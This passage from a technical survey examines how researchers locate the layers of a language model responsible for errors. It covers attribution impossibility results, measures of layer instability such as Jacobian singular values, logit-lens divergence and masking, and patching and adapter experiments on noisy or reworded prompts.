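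The two people who diagnosed failures from Tan and colleagues' traces labelled each case independently. After a first round, they discussed their disagreements and agreed on clearer definitions.

| Stage | Benchmark | Agreement on whether the trace explains the failure | Agreement on the failure pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | IFEval | 71.4% of 21 | 38.9% of 18 |
| Before discussion | MATH | 50.0% of 16 | 40.0% of 5 |
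| Before discussion | EvalPlus | 47.4% of 19 | 58.3% of 12 |
| After discussion | EvalPlus | 88.2% of 34 | 83.3% of 24 |

At first, the readers agreed on failure patterns only 39 percent of the time. This is less than the roughly 55 percent expected from two people assigning labels at random in the proportions of the final IFEval labels.

The discussion seems to have helped a lot, but the researchers then measured agreement only on EvalPlus, the coding benchmark. There were few cases, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure patterns is wide, from 64 to 93 percent. We don't know whether readers would agree as well on instructions or mathematics, or whether two new readers would assign the same labels using the same written definitions.

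The two readers could also agree on a wrong explanation of a heatmap, because both knew the right answer and which words should have mattered. Mixing in heatmaps with the scores shuffled among the words, without telling the readers, could test for this. If they "explained" many of those too, the share of failures that a real heatmap explains would mean much less.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that some kinds of scores can be no better than guessing for predicting how a model behaves. The main result concerns methods that are both complete, meaning the scores add up to the change from the baseline output, and *linear*, meaning roughly that when a model only adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients is one such method.

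The idea behind the proof is easy to see with one input $x$, a baseline of 0 and two functions:

$$f(x) = 0.5x, \qquad g(x) = 1.5x - 2\max(0,\, x - 1)$$

Both functions are 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$, so a complete method must give the input a score of 1 for both. But at $x = 2$, a small increase in the input raises $f$ and lowers $g$, so nobody can predict the effect of the increase from the score alone. One can construct such a pair for any score in a flexible enough class of models, including ordinary neural networks.

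AttnLRP isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. For $g$, it gives the input a score of −1 and the bias a score of 2. The negative sign is correct for a small increase in the input, which would lower the output. But it is misleading for removal, because setting the input to 0 also lowers the output, and a single number can't describe both effects.

The theorem is about the worst case. It assumes that we know only the model's general class and the scores, and that we want to predict the model's behaviour near the current input. Trained models may be much easier to predict than the pairs in the proof. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that simple sums of scores often predict the effects of removing text quite well, provided the scores are fitted to actual removals. This is consistent with the theorem, but it suggests that adding up scores can be useful in practice.

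Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out, then testing it by running the model on changed inputs. Sun and colleagues, who cite the theorems among their reasons for distrusting token scores, do much the same when they search for triggers. How practical this is depends on prompt length. An average IFEval prompt has 54 tokens, so removing each token in turn takes 54 runs and removing each pair takes 1,431. An average GAIA2 prompt has 12,374 tokens, which make about 77 million pairs, and a trace is one of the few practical ways to choose which pairs to try.

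## How is an unstable layer identified?

A gradient trace starts with a wrong token and works backwards. Some researchers start with the layers instead, looking for one where something changes an unusual amount and treating it as a likely place for errors. They call such a layer unstable, but the word covers several different measurements. For example, a layer may strongly magnify small disturbances but barely change the model's preferred next token.

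### Growth of a small perturbation

Suppose we add a very small vector (a perturbation) to a hidden state and let the model continue. If the perturbation has length 0.010 before a layer and 0.025 after it, the layer has stretched it by a factor of 2.5. Perturbations in other directions may grow less or shrink. The largest possible factor is the largest singular value of the layer's Jacobian $J$:

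$$\sigma_{\max}(J) = \max_{\delta \neq 0} \frac{\|J\delta\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

Now suppose that three layers in a row stretch a perturbation by 1.2, 2.5 and 1.1. It ends up 3.3 times as long as it began, and the second layer stands out. To summarise the growth over several layers, researchers average the logarithms of the factors, which gives a *finite-time Lyapunov exponent*:

$$\frac{\ln 1.2 + \ln 2.5 + \ln 1.1}{3} = \frac{0.18 + 0.92 + 0.10}{3} \approx 0.40$$

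The exponent is positive for growth and negative for shrinkage. An exponent of 0.40 is equivalent to stretching by a factor of 1.49 at every layer. Three layers that each stretched by that factor would have the same exponent, so we need the separate terms rather than their average to find an unstable layer.

In the study of chaos, Lyapunov exponents describe how small perturbations grow over infinitely many steps. A transformer has a finite number of layers, so *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the finite version. It defines one exponent, $\frac{1}{T}\ln s_i$, for each singular value $s_i$ of the Jacobian across all $T$ layers.

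The product of the layers' largest singular values is only an upper bound on how much the layers together can amplify a perturbation, as *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) notes. For example, suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. One layer triples a perturbation in the first number and shrinks one in the second to a third of its size, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer's largest singular value is 3, so the product is 9, but after both layers every perturbation is back to its original size.

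Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured exponents in the open Pythia models and found that training makes each layer stretch perturbations more. But it also makes consecutive layers stretch them in less aligned directions, so a chart of each layer's maximum stretch exaggerates the total growth.

Eigenvalues can mislead in the opposite direction, by understating growth. If a layer takes two numbers and adds five times the second to the first, both eigenvalues of its Jacobian are 1, which suggests no growth. But its largest singular value is about 5.2, so the layer can enlarge a change in its input by that factor. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed all the eigenvalues of the layer Jacobians in three language models. The early layers were far from symmetric, which allows this kind of hidden growth,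 while the late layers were nearly symmetric. Training produced this trend, so early and late layers will differ even when nothing has gone wrong.

### How to compute the largest singular value

For a 100-token prompt and hidden states of 1,536 numbers, the Jacobian of an attention sublayer has about 24 billion entries, which is too many to write out. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, avoid building it by using *power iteration*. They start with a random perturbation, compute the Jacobian's effect on it, apply the transposed Jacobian to the result with a backward pass, and rescale the output to length 1. Each round turns the perturbation further towards the direction that the sublayer stretches most. They use 50 rounds for each attention sublayer.

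This calculation uses derivatives but needs no error token or contrast token, so it is easy to apply. However, the direction of greatest stretch may not affect the choice between "Florida" and "Tallahassee".

We also need to compute the singular values for each prompt separately. If a layer triples a perturbation on one prompt, and triples and reverses it on another, the two Jacobians average to zero. Ostrow and colleagues found that the singular values of averaged Jacobians differed clearly from those of individual Jacobians in four open models.

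### Which parts of a layer stretch perturbations

Jaca and colleagues measured each part of a layer separately in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and repeated the analysis on Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. The largest singular value of the feed-forward sublayer was above 1 at every layer and rose towards the end of the network. On average, the feed-forward sublayers also magnified perturbations in random directions in all but the first few layers.

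Attention sublayers also had largest singular values above 1 throughout. These values grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, and at least part of that growth may come from combining changes across more positions. If 100 positions all copy from the same token, a perturbation of length 1 at that token changes each position by length 1, and the combined change has length 10. With 400 positions, it has length 20. A longer prompt then looks less stable even though no single position has changed more.

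Normalisation mostly counteracts this growth. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54. A small perturbation of (0.03, 0.04), along the same line, disappears because normalisation removes any change in length. A perturbation of (−0.04, 0.03), at right angles to the vector, shrinks by a factor of 3.54. The researchers describe normalisation as a contracting step, but their formula implies that it enlarges perturbations at right angles when the vector's root mean square is below 1.

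The residual stream carries the original perturbation past each sublayer, including the part that normalisation removed from the sublayer's input. The sublayer's output perturbation is then added to the original, and the two can add up or partly cancel. For example, a sublayer that outputs −1.5 times its input magnifies perturbations when we measure it alone, but the stream then contains 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 times the original perturbation, which is half the size.

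This helps explain why measurements of sublayers and of whole layers can disagree. Jaca and colleagues found that small perturbations sent through the complete model grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers. Perturbations therefore shrink overall in the late layers, even though those layers have the most expansive feed-forward sublayers. Someone looking for "the unstable layer" could choose the end of the network from the sublayer measurements or the beginning from the whole-layer measurements.

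Even a perturbation that grows strongly may leave the output unchanged, because it changes a greedy model's next token only if it reverses the order of the top two logits. In about 90 percent of the pairs of runs the researchers compared, the original and perturbed runs began with identical tokens. They diverged quickly once one token differed.

### Correcting for growing hidden states

Because hidden states tend to get longer from layer to layer, a perturbation may grow only because everything else does. What usually matters to the next sublayer is the size of the perturbation relative to the hidden state. In the three-layer example, we can divide one growth factor by the other:

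| Layer | Growth of perturbation | Growth of hidden state | Relative growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.00 |

After the correction for vector length, the second layer no longer stands out, and the mean exponent falls from 0.40 to 0.04. Without this correction, a chart of perturbation growth may mostly reflect vector length.

### Changes in the intermediate prediction

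We can also use the logit lens to compare the model's intermediate predictions from layer to layer. A common measure of the difference between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac12\sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \frac12\sum_v Q(v)\ln\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If the logit lens gives "Florida" a probability of 0.2 and "Tallahassee" 0.8 after one layer, and these probabilities are swapped after the next layer, the divergence is 0.19.

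Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *SAKED*, subtract this divergence from 1 to get a stability score for each layer of a vision-language model, which writes text about images. In one caption, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned people who weren't in the picture. The divergence for the word "people" rose sharply around layer 28, after several stable layers.

The score doesn't depend on which way the prediction moved. In the example above, the layer changed the answer from right to wrong. A layer that made the reverse change would have the same divergence of 0.19, so this measure alone can't distinguish a layer that introduces an error from one that corrects it.

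To reduce hallucinations, the researchers combine the layer score with two others, which measure whether attention heads attend to the same parts of the image and whether neighbouring words rely on the same region. At each token, they find the most and least stable layers in a chosen range. They then favour tokens that the most stable layer rates higher than the least stable layer does. In a test with 500 images, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 42.8 to 35.0 percent on average across five models.

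Only part of this gain depends on the divergence between layers. In a separate test on four of the models, leaving it out raised the share of faulty captions from 35.7 to 38.6 percent. The effect was 6.2 percentage points for InstructBLIP but only 0.2 for Qwen2.5-VL, which is one caption out of 500. The best range of layers was 26 to 30 for LLaVA-1.5, 22 to 26 for InstructBLIP and 16 to 20 for Qwen2.5-VL. Li, Kong and colleagues chose settings like these separately for each model and compared them on the same benchmark they used for their main results, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

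### Reversals in the prediction

A prediction can also change direction. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, subtract each layer's logit-lens probabilities from the next layer's, and compare two successive changes:

$$\Delta p^{l} = p^{l} - p^{l-1}, \qquad c^{l} = \frac{\Delta p^{l} \cdot \Delta p^{l-1}}{\|\Delta p^{l}\|\,\|\Delta p^{l-1}\|}$$

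A value of 1 means that the prediction kept moving in the same direction, and −1 means that it then moved in exactly the opposite direction. If only two answers are possible and the probability of "Florida" goes from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.4, the value is −1.

The paper calls these changes gradients, by analogy with research that treats a transformer's layers as steps of gradient descent. The changes are differences between probabilities, and computing them involves no derivative or backward pass.

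Because the formula divides by the size of both changes, a tiny reversal can count as much as a large one. A probability that goes from 0.300 to 0.301 and back also gives −1. As with the divergence, a reversal may be a correction. If one layer wrongly shifts the prediction towards "Florida" and the next shifts it back towards "Tallahassee", the method flags the second layer.

When a value falls below a threshold, the method blends the layer's hidden state with the previous layer's, which weakens whatever the layer added. The researchers designed the blend to be stronger for sharper reversals. But with their best setting, the formula keeps about half of the addition (49.7 to 50.0 percent) for every flagged layer, however sharp the reversal.

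The effects were small. With LLaMA3-8B, accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose from 39.7 to 41.7 percent, a gain of about 17 of its 817 questions. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, it rose from 54.9 to 55.4 percent. LLaMA2-7B also improved on most tests but got slightly worse on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

The result also depends on the first layer where the method may act. These are the GSM8K scores for LLaMA3-8B, which has 32 layers:

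| First layer where the method may act | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 37.2% |
| 8 | 45.3% |
| 12 | 53.1% |
| 16 | 55.4% |
| 20 | 54.7% |
| 24 | 55.0% |
| Method not in use | 54.9% |

Many reversals in the early layers must be harmless or even necessary, since weakening those layers made the model lose nearly a third of its correct answers. The improvement from layer 16 onwards is too small to show that late reversals reliably indicate a problem. Halving the additions of randomly chosen late layers would be a useful comparison, but the paper doesn't include it.

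### Disagreement between hidden states

We can avoid the logit lens by comparing the hidden states directly. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, do this in a method they call CoCoA. They take a short passage that the model might write next, average the hidden states of its tokens at each layer, and measure how much the direction of the average changes. If $H_l$ is the average at layer $l$, and the middle layers run from $m$ to $n$, one version of the score is

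$$D = \frac{1}{n-m+1}\sum_{l=m}^{n-1}\big(1 - \cos(H_l, H_{l+1})\big)$$

Another version compares the final layer with each middle layer, meaning those between one third and two thirds of the way through the network. It uses the middle layers because earlier research suggests that models retrieve facts there.

Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so growth in the hidden states doesn't affect the score. But it can be insensitive to changes in the smaller numbers in a vector when a few others are much larger. Ostrow and colleagues mention this imbalance as a known feature of transformer hidden states. If a state changes from (100, 1) to (100, −1), the cosine distance is only 0.0002, even though the second number has changed sign and could be the one that separates "Florida" from "Tallahassee".

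Whenever several next tokens are plausible, CoCoA generates a passage from each and subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the passage's log-probability. A variant gives the penalty more weight when the passage is less probable. The researchers tested this variant with Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, using another model to judge whether the answers were truthful and informative:

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Product of the two |
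|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greedy decoding | 66.0% | 57.3% | 37.8% |
| Choosing between passages, without the penalty | 76.3% | 55.4% | 42.2% |
| Choosing between passages, with the penalty | 80.0% | 62.8% | 50.2% |

Nearly three quarters of the gain in truthfulness comes from choosing between whole passages, without any measure of disagreement. The penalty has a larger effect on informativeness. With the same version of the score, the product fell from 42.7 to 40.2 percent for Qwen2.5-14B, so the benefit isn't consistent across models. The method takes about 1.3 times as long per token as greedy decoding.

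The range of layers also matters. On Llama, using all the layers gave a product of 42.8 percent, barely better than using no penalty, while using layers 10 to 21 gave 48.1 percent. This fits the idea that useful disagreement occurs in the middle of the network, but the researchers compared the ranges on the same questions they used for the main results.

Unlike most of the studies here, Subbalakshmi and colleagues' compares true and false answers statistically. The scores separated the two on TruthfulQA and a set of summaries, with p-values below $10^{-13}$. But they tested the combined score, which includes the passage's log-probability. True answers may have been more probable, so the test doesn't show how well disagreement works by itself.

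CoCoA also produces one number for each passage, not for each layer. We could compare the terms of the sum to find the two layers that differ most, but the study doesn't test whether those layers have any special connection with the error.

### Attention that varies between prompts

Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2025), in *SYMLoc*, define instability as variation in attention. They identify five kinds of words that often accompany hallucinations: negations, names, numbers, exceptions and modifiers such as "least". For each prompt and layer, they compute the average attention that words of one kind receive. The measure of instability is the standard deviation across prompts. If $a_k$ is the average attention in prompt $k$, and $\mu$ is the mean over all $N$ prompts, it is

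$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(a_k - \mu)^2}$$

In Gemma and Llama models, this number peaked in layers 2 to 4. In Gemma-2-2B, it reached about 0.17 at layer 2 and stayed between 0.05 and 0.08 in deeper layers. Lamba and colleagues conclude that hallucinations begin in the early layers. They also saw a rise at the end of the network, which they attribute to how the model produces its output.

The formula can produce variation even when a layer is stable. The average attention weight per token is 0.1 in a prompt of 10 tokens but 0.025 in a prompt of 40, so a mix of short and long prompts will have a large standard deviation even if the model treats every negation the same way. If later layers put most of their attention on the start-of-sequence marker, the weights on the other words have less room to vary, which alone could make the standard deviation peak in the early layers.

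Comparing right and wrong answers would help to rule this out, but the paper reports the variation for all answers together. That comparison would hardly be possible for Gemma-2-2B on TruthfulQA, because the study counts more than 99 percent of the answers as hallucinations for each kind of word. Different models also have very similar profiles, with correlations above 0.8. Lamba and colleagues see this as a structural property of transformers. If so, we would expect the same early peak when the model answers correctly.

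They also look at single prompts. In "Which of these countries is not a member of the Arctic Council?", the word "not" gets less attention than "Which" at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B (0.045 against 0.115). This illustrates the idea, but a word can affect the answer without getting the most attention.

The researchers decided against a gradient-based score for each input token, partly because its average stayed flat or declined across layers. This is weak evidence against gradients, because a method that conserves relevance gives a flat average whether or not one layer is responsible for an error.

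### Masking a layer

A more direct test is to disturb one layer and see how much the final output changes. *LayerTracer* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) masks the output of one attention sublayer at a time and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's original and new next-token distributions. It calls the layer with the largest divergence the *vulnerable layer*. For a 28-layer model, this takes 28 extra forward passes per prompt and no backward pass.

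Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 500 examples from a dataset of synonyms and antonyms. In the smallest model, masking early or late layers changed the output much more than masking the middle ones. In larger models, the effect varied less between layers, although late layers were still relatively sensitive. They interpret this as greater robustness, but larger models also have more layers, so each one may simply do a smaller part of the computation.

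The divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so masking a layer might change it by shifting probability between two irrelevant tokens, while leaving the preference for "Florida" over "Tallahassee" unchanged. For a particular error, it would make more sense to record the change in the logit difference. The study was meant to help design models that combine different kinds of layers, and it doesn't separate right predictions from wrong ones.

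Wu and colleagues also look for the layer where the final answer first becomes likely. They take the token that the model finally ranks highest, use the logit lens to track its probability across layers, and choose the layer where that probability rises most as a share of its new value. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 counts as 99 percent, while a rise from 0.3 to 0.6 counts as 50 percent, so the choice can depend on very small probabilities. The largest rise usually came in the second half of the network. If the model's answer is wrong, the method finds the layer where that answer emerges, but it would find a similar layer for a right answer.

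### Which measures use gradients?

Only the singular values and the Lyapunov exponents derived from Jacobians use gradients in the mathematical sense. The other measures can still complement a gradient trace, and most take little extra computation.

| Measure | Uses derivatives? | Extra computation | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | Yes | Many forward and backward calculations per layer | One layer on one prompt |
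| Growth of an actual perturbation | No | One forward pass per perturbation | Every layer on one prompt |
| Divergence between adjacent predictions | No | A logit-lens reading at each layer | Every layer at one token |
| Reversal of the prediction | No | A logit-lens reading at each layer | Every layer at one token |
| Disagreement between hidden states | No | Very little, apart from generating candidate passages | A passage over a range of layers |
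| Variation in attention | No | One forward pass for each of many prompts | One layer over a set of prompts |
| Effect of masking | No | One forward pass per layer | Every layer on one prompt |

### What does a normal layer look like?

Late layers often change the prediction a lot, whether the answer is right or wrong, because many answers only become likely in the second half of the network. The predictions of neighbouring layers therefore have to diverge sharply somewhere in that half, so a large divergence does not by itself identify an unstable layer. The jumps in relevance that Tan and colleagues found in layers 20 to 26 raise the same difficulty. Similarly, in decoder layer skipping, a reversal at the final layer does not necessarily mean that layer should be skipped, because training has fitted the unembedding matrix to its output.

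The logit lens may be unreliable in early layers, because training never fitted the unembedding matrix to those hidden states. A large change in its output between layers 3 and 4 could mean that the model has changed its prediction, or only that the hidden state has changed in a way that the lens decodes incorrectly. The tuned lens, which Ostrow and colleagues mention, applies a learned correction for each layer before the unembedding matrix. If the change disappears with the tuned lens, it was probably a decoding error.

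The best comparison for a layer is therefore the same layer on prompts that the model answers correctly. Suppose we measure the divergence between adjacent predictions for the Tampa error and for 50 similar questions with right answers:

| Layer | Tampa error | Average on right answers | Standard deviation | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 4 standard deviations |
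| 25 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.5 standard deviations |

Layer 12's divergence is unusual for that layer. Layer 25's divergence is larger but normal for layer 25, so someone who looked only at a chart of the Tampa error would have picked layer 25 instead.

Checking many layers also makes it likely that one will stand out by chance. Applying five measures to each of 28 layers gives 140 values. If 5 percent of values on right answers count as unusual, we would expect about seven unusual values even when the error is unrelated to any of the measures.

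### A procedure for a single error

The following steps deal with these problems for an error such as "Florida":

1. Choose one measure and one token position before looking at any results. For a wrong next token, the divergence between adjacent logit-lens predictions at the last prompt position is a reasonable start. If the question is whether small changes to the input could alter the answer, perturbation growth is more suitable.

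2. Collect at least 50 prompts of the same kind and similar length that the model answers correctly. For the Tampa error, these could be questions about the capitals of states that contain other cities. Take the measurement where the model is about to write its answer.

3. Measure every layer on the failing prompt and on all the others. For perturbation growth, use several random directions and divide by the length of the hidden state. Then halve the perturbation and check that the growth factors stay the same. If they don't, it may be too large for a linear approximation or so small that rounding errors dominate, as Jaca and colleagues found for very small perturbations in 16-bit arithmetic.

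4. Subtract each layer's average on the correctly answered prompts and divide by its standard deviation there. The result shows how unusual the layer is compared with its own normal behaviour.

5. Note the largest value across all layers for the failing prompt. Do the same for each correctly answered prompt, comparing it with the remaining ones. If several of the 50 have a largest value as high as the failing prompt's, we have no good evidence of an unstable layer. This comparison allows for the number of layers.

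6. Reword the failing question in a few ways that still produce the error, and check whether the same layer stands out each time. Then try a measure with different weaknesses. If a logit-lens jump at layer 12 also appears with the tuned lens, and masking layer 12 changes the logit difference unusually much, the finding is stronger. With 51 prompts and 28 layers, the masking test takes 1,428 extra forward passes, which is practical for short prompts.

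7. Report the layer together with the measure, the token position and the comparison prompts. "Layer 12 had an unusually large change in its logit-lens prediction" is a claim that someone else can check, and it gives a specific layer to test by intervention.

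## Is the layer that looks unstable the one that causes the error?

Researchers usually test whether a layer that looks unstable causes the error by patching in activations from a successful run. So far, patching has tended to work best at layers other than the ones that change most.

### Three maps of the same failures

A study from August 2026 examined models that solve a mathematics problem from GSM8K but fail once it contains typos or similar noise. The researchers tested six kinds of noise, including scanning errors, stray spaces and homophones, and mapped each model's layers in three ways. The *sensitivity* map shows how far the hidden states on the noisy problem are from those on the clean one. The *causality* map shows how many wrong answers become correct when the clean hidden state replaces the noisy one at a given layer. The *repair* map shows how accuracy changes after training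 a small adapter, a set of extra weights, in a given part of the network.

Before relying on the causality map, they ran an identity patch, which puts an activation back where it came from. This should always give the right answer, so its success rate is a ceiling for other patches. They required a success rate of at least 80 percent, and only two of the five models reached it.

| Model | Identity patch succeeds | Typo difference removed by the last layer | Correlation between sensitivity and causality |
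|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% | 39.5% | −0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | 0.5% | −0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | at most 65% | 1.5% | −0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | 34.5% | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 1.8% | 0.03 |

In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3, the sensitivity and causality maps were nearly opposite. But neighbouring layers behave alike, so the correlations are based on fewer independent points than there are layers. The researchers estimate about three to five per curve.

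Patching early layers restored the most correct answers, but this doesn't mean that those layers caused the errors. The noise enters with the input words, and an early patch can remove it before attention carries it to other positions. In Llama-3, the difference grows with depth while patches become less effective, so we would expect the size of the difference and the effectiveness of patches to be negatively correlated even if no layer did anything unusual. This explanation fits Phi-3.5 less well because its later layers reduce the difference.

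In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2, the noise causes a large difference in the early layers, and later layers remove a third or more of it. In the other three models, almost none of the difference caused by typos disappears, and most of it builds up late. This late build-up is stronger in larger models. The ratio of late to early divergence is 1.6, 2.9 and 4.1 in the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. In two Llama models, it is 2.1 at 1 billion parameters and 5.3 at 8 billion.

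In larger models, then, a chart of divergence points even more clearly to the end of the network. But in Qwen2.5-14B, which also passed the identity check, restoring layer 23 of 48 rescued 82.1 percent of the failures. Restoring the last layer rescued 26.2 percent, and a random patch rescued 20.5 percent.

The sensitivity map also had nearly the same shape on three benchmarks in the two models where the researchers compared benchmarks, with correlations above 0.95. Much of the map therefore reflects the model rather than a particular error. The gap between failing and successful problems was widest in the deep layers, so late divergence may still help detect a failure, even though early patches are better at reversing it.

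### Where an adapter helps

For the repair map, the researchers trained adapters on noisy problems, usually in five neighbouring layers at a time. The table gives the change in accuracy on noisy problems, in percentage points, for the three models with usable results. (Mistral's adapters suffered from an unsuitable learning rate, and Gemma-2 barely responded to adapters anywhere.)

| Model | Layers 0–4 | Worst window | Deepest window | All layers |
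|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −5.3 (layers 10–14) | +0.2 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | −7.8 (layers 8–11) | +0.3 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −2.5 | −6.4 (layers 5–9) | +1.1 | −9.9 |

Most adapters made the models worse, and the best ones hardly helped. The researchers had expected layers 8 to 11 of Qwen2.5-7B to be the best place for an adapter, based on the size of the weight gradients and a measure of the weight matrices, but those layers turned out to be the worst.

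A patch inserts the exact clean state for one problem, but an adapter must apply one learned correction to every input, including clean ones, and a change in an early layer affects everything the later layers compute. The researchers call this *cascade disruption*. In all four models they checked, adapters that disturbed clean problems more also tended to lower accuracy on noisy ones, though none of these correlations was significant with six windows per model. Adapters in the earliest windows caused the most disturbance, but accuracy fell most with adapters somewhat deeper, so cascade disruption can't be the whole explanation.

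The researchers conclude that the layers flagged by their diagnostics are the most damaging places for an adapter. Their table supports a weaker claim for the causality map. Patching worked best in early layers, and adapters in layers 0 to 4 did harm, but less than adapters a little deeper.

The damage may also depend on long answers, where small disturbances can add up from token to token. On MMLU, where the model only has to choose an option, an adapter in layers 10 to 14 of Phi-3.5 lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. An adapter in any other window of layers in Phi-3.5 or Qwen2.5-7B changed accuracy by no more than half a point.

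An earlier version of the evaluation cut answers off after 100 tokens and scored the unfinished ones as empty. In that version, one adapter seemed to raise Phi-3.5's accuracy by 7.3 points, probably because it made answers shorter. When the model had room to finish its answers, the same adapter lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

### How a layer can change a lot without changing the answer

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the logit difference $\Delta$ between "Florida" and "Tallahassee" equals the first number. On the clean prompt the state is (−1, 3), and the model correctly writes "Tallahassee". One typo changes the state to (−1, 13), a distance of 10, without affecting the answer. Another changes it to (0.2, 3), a distance of only 1.2, and the model writes "Florida".

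Grant, Han and colleagues call the directions that don't affect the output the *behavioural null-space* in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025). A layer can also change a lot in a direction that can affect the output without changing the answer, if the right answer scores far enough above the alternatives or a later layer reverses the change.

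Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* how much the direction matters in Qwen3-32B. They took 72 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly in their original wording but incorrectly when reworded. At layer 54 of 64, they moved the state at the final position halfway back to its value on the original question. This fixed 51.4 percent of the errors, while random moves of the same length fixed 2.8 percent.

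The size of the change can still help predict failures. Across 2,394 reworded questions, the right answer's lead on the original question predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.869. Adding the distance between the hidden states at layer 52 and its growth over the next two layers raised this to 0.953. However, the researchers had chosen those layers using the same questions, and on a second dataset the combined score did worse than the lead alone (0.926 against 0.956).

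The errors also depended on the order of the answer options, which has nothing to do with any layer. When Hu and colleagues listed the options in four different orders, 28 of 32 harmful rewordings caused an error in only one order, and none caused an error in all four.

### When no single layer brings back the answer

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, tested models on 677 pairs of GSM8K problems. To make the second version in each pair, they swapped the characters' names or rewrote numbers (changing "$5" to "5 dollars", for example), which shouldn't matter to anyone who understands the problem. For each model, they took the first 60 problems it got right in the original version and wrong in the new one. They restored the original hidden states at the positions where the two versions differed, one layer at a time. Separately, they set the output of one sublayer at a time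 to zero. In the last two columns, a failure counts as fixed if the intervention worked in at least one layer.

| Model | Right answers that became wrong, as a share of all pairs | Fixed by patching | Fixed by removing a feed-forward sublayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 71.7% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 5.0% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 0% | 48% |

Han and colleagues describe failures as localized in Llama-3, distributed in Mistral and entangled in Qwen. They think the disturbance passes through a bottleneck in Llama-3 but spreads along redundant pathways in the other two models.

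An error may have no single responsible layer, because two layers can be redundant, with either one enough to cause it. For example, if layers 10 and 20 each add 1 to $\Delta$ and the rest of the model contributes −0.5, the total is 1.5 and the model writes "Florida". Suppose each layer's clean output would add nothing. Restoring the clean output of either layer alone lowers $\Delta$ to 0.5 and leaves the error in place, so a test of one layer at a time would find no cause. Restoring both lowers $\Delta$ to −0.5 and fixes the error.

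A "localized" error can also have more than one location. If five layers each add 0.3 and the rest of the model contributes −1.3, $\Delta$ is 0.2, and restoring any one of the five fixes the error. Something like this may happen in Llama-3, where removing a feed-forward sublayer fixed the error at about five different layers per problem on average.

Still, redundancy may not explain the zero for Qwen. Restoring the changed words just after the first layer nearly recreates the original problem, which the model solved, so we would expect at least the earliest patches to work in any model. The patches may have failed because the positions didn't match. "$5" and "5 dollars" can take different numbers of tokens, and then a patch may insert the state of the wrong word. For this reason, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, patched only prompts with replaced or shuffled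 tokens and left out typos and synonyms. An identity patch like the one in the typo study would help to show whether the procedure failed or the error is distributed.

The successes from removing sublayers also need a control. Qwen has 28 feed-forward sublayers, which gives 28 chances to disturb a model that can already solve the original problem. Some of those disturbances may produce the right answer by luck.

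When Han and colleagues tried to repair the failures by fine-tuning selected layers or adding a correction vector, the best result was 12.2 percent for Llama-3, 7.2 percent for Qwen and 5.2 percent for Mistral. The order of the models fits their account. But patching had fixed nearly three quarters of the Llama-3 failures, so finding a layer where restoration works does not mean a general repair will work there.

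### When the difference starts with a random draw

In the studies so far, the right and wrong runs start from different prompts. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) used the same prompt for both. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed each of 61 prompts 20 times with random sampling, and for 27 of them it gave at least two right and two wrong answers. For example, it sometimes named the capital of Myanmar as Naypyidaw and sometimes as Yangon. Until the model samples the first token, the two kinds of run have identical hidden states, so the difference between them comes from the random draw, and no layer can account for it.

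Akarlar then patched one layer at a time just after the first token, with 24 trials per layer. Copying a state from a run with a correct answer into a run with a false one corrected the answer in 33.3 percent of trials at the best layer. Copying in the other direction corrupted the answer in up to 87.5 percent of trials. States from correct answers to other prompts corrected 12.5 percent of false runs, and resampling gave a correct answer 10.4 percent of the time. Akarlar concludes that a model can easily start hallucinating but has difficulty recovering.

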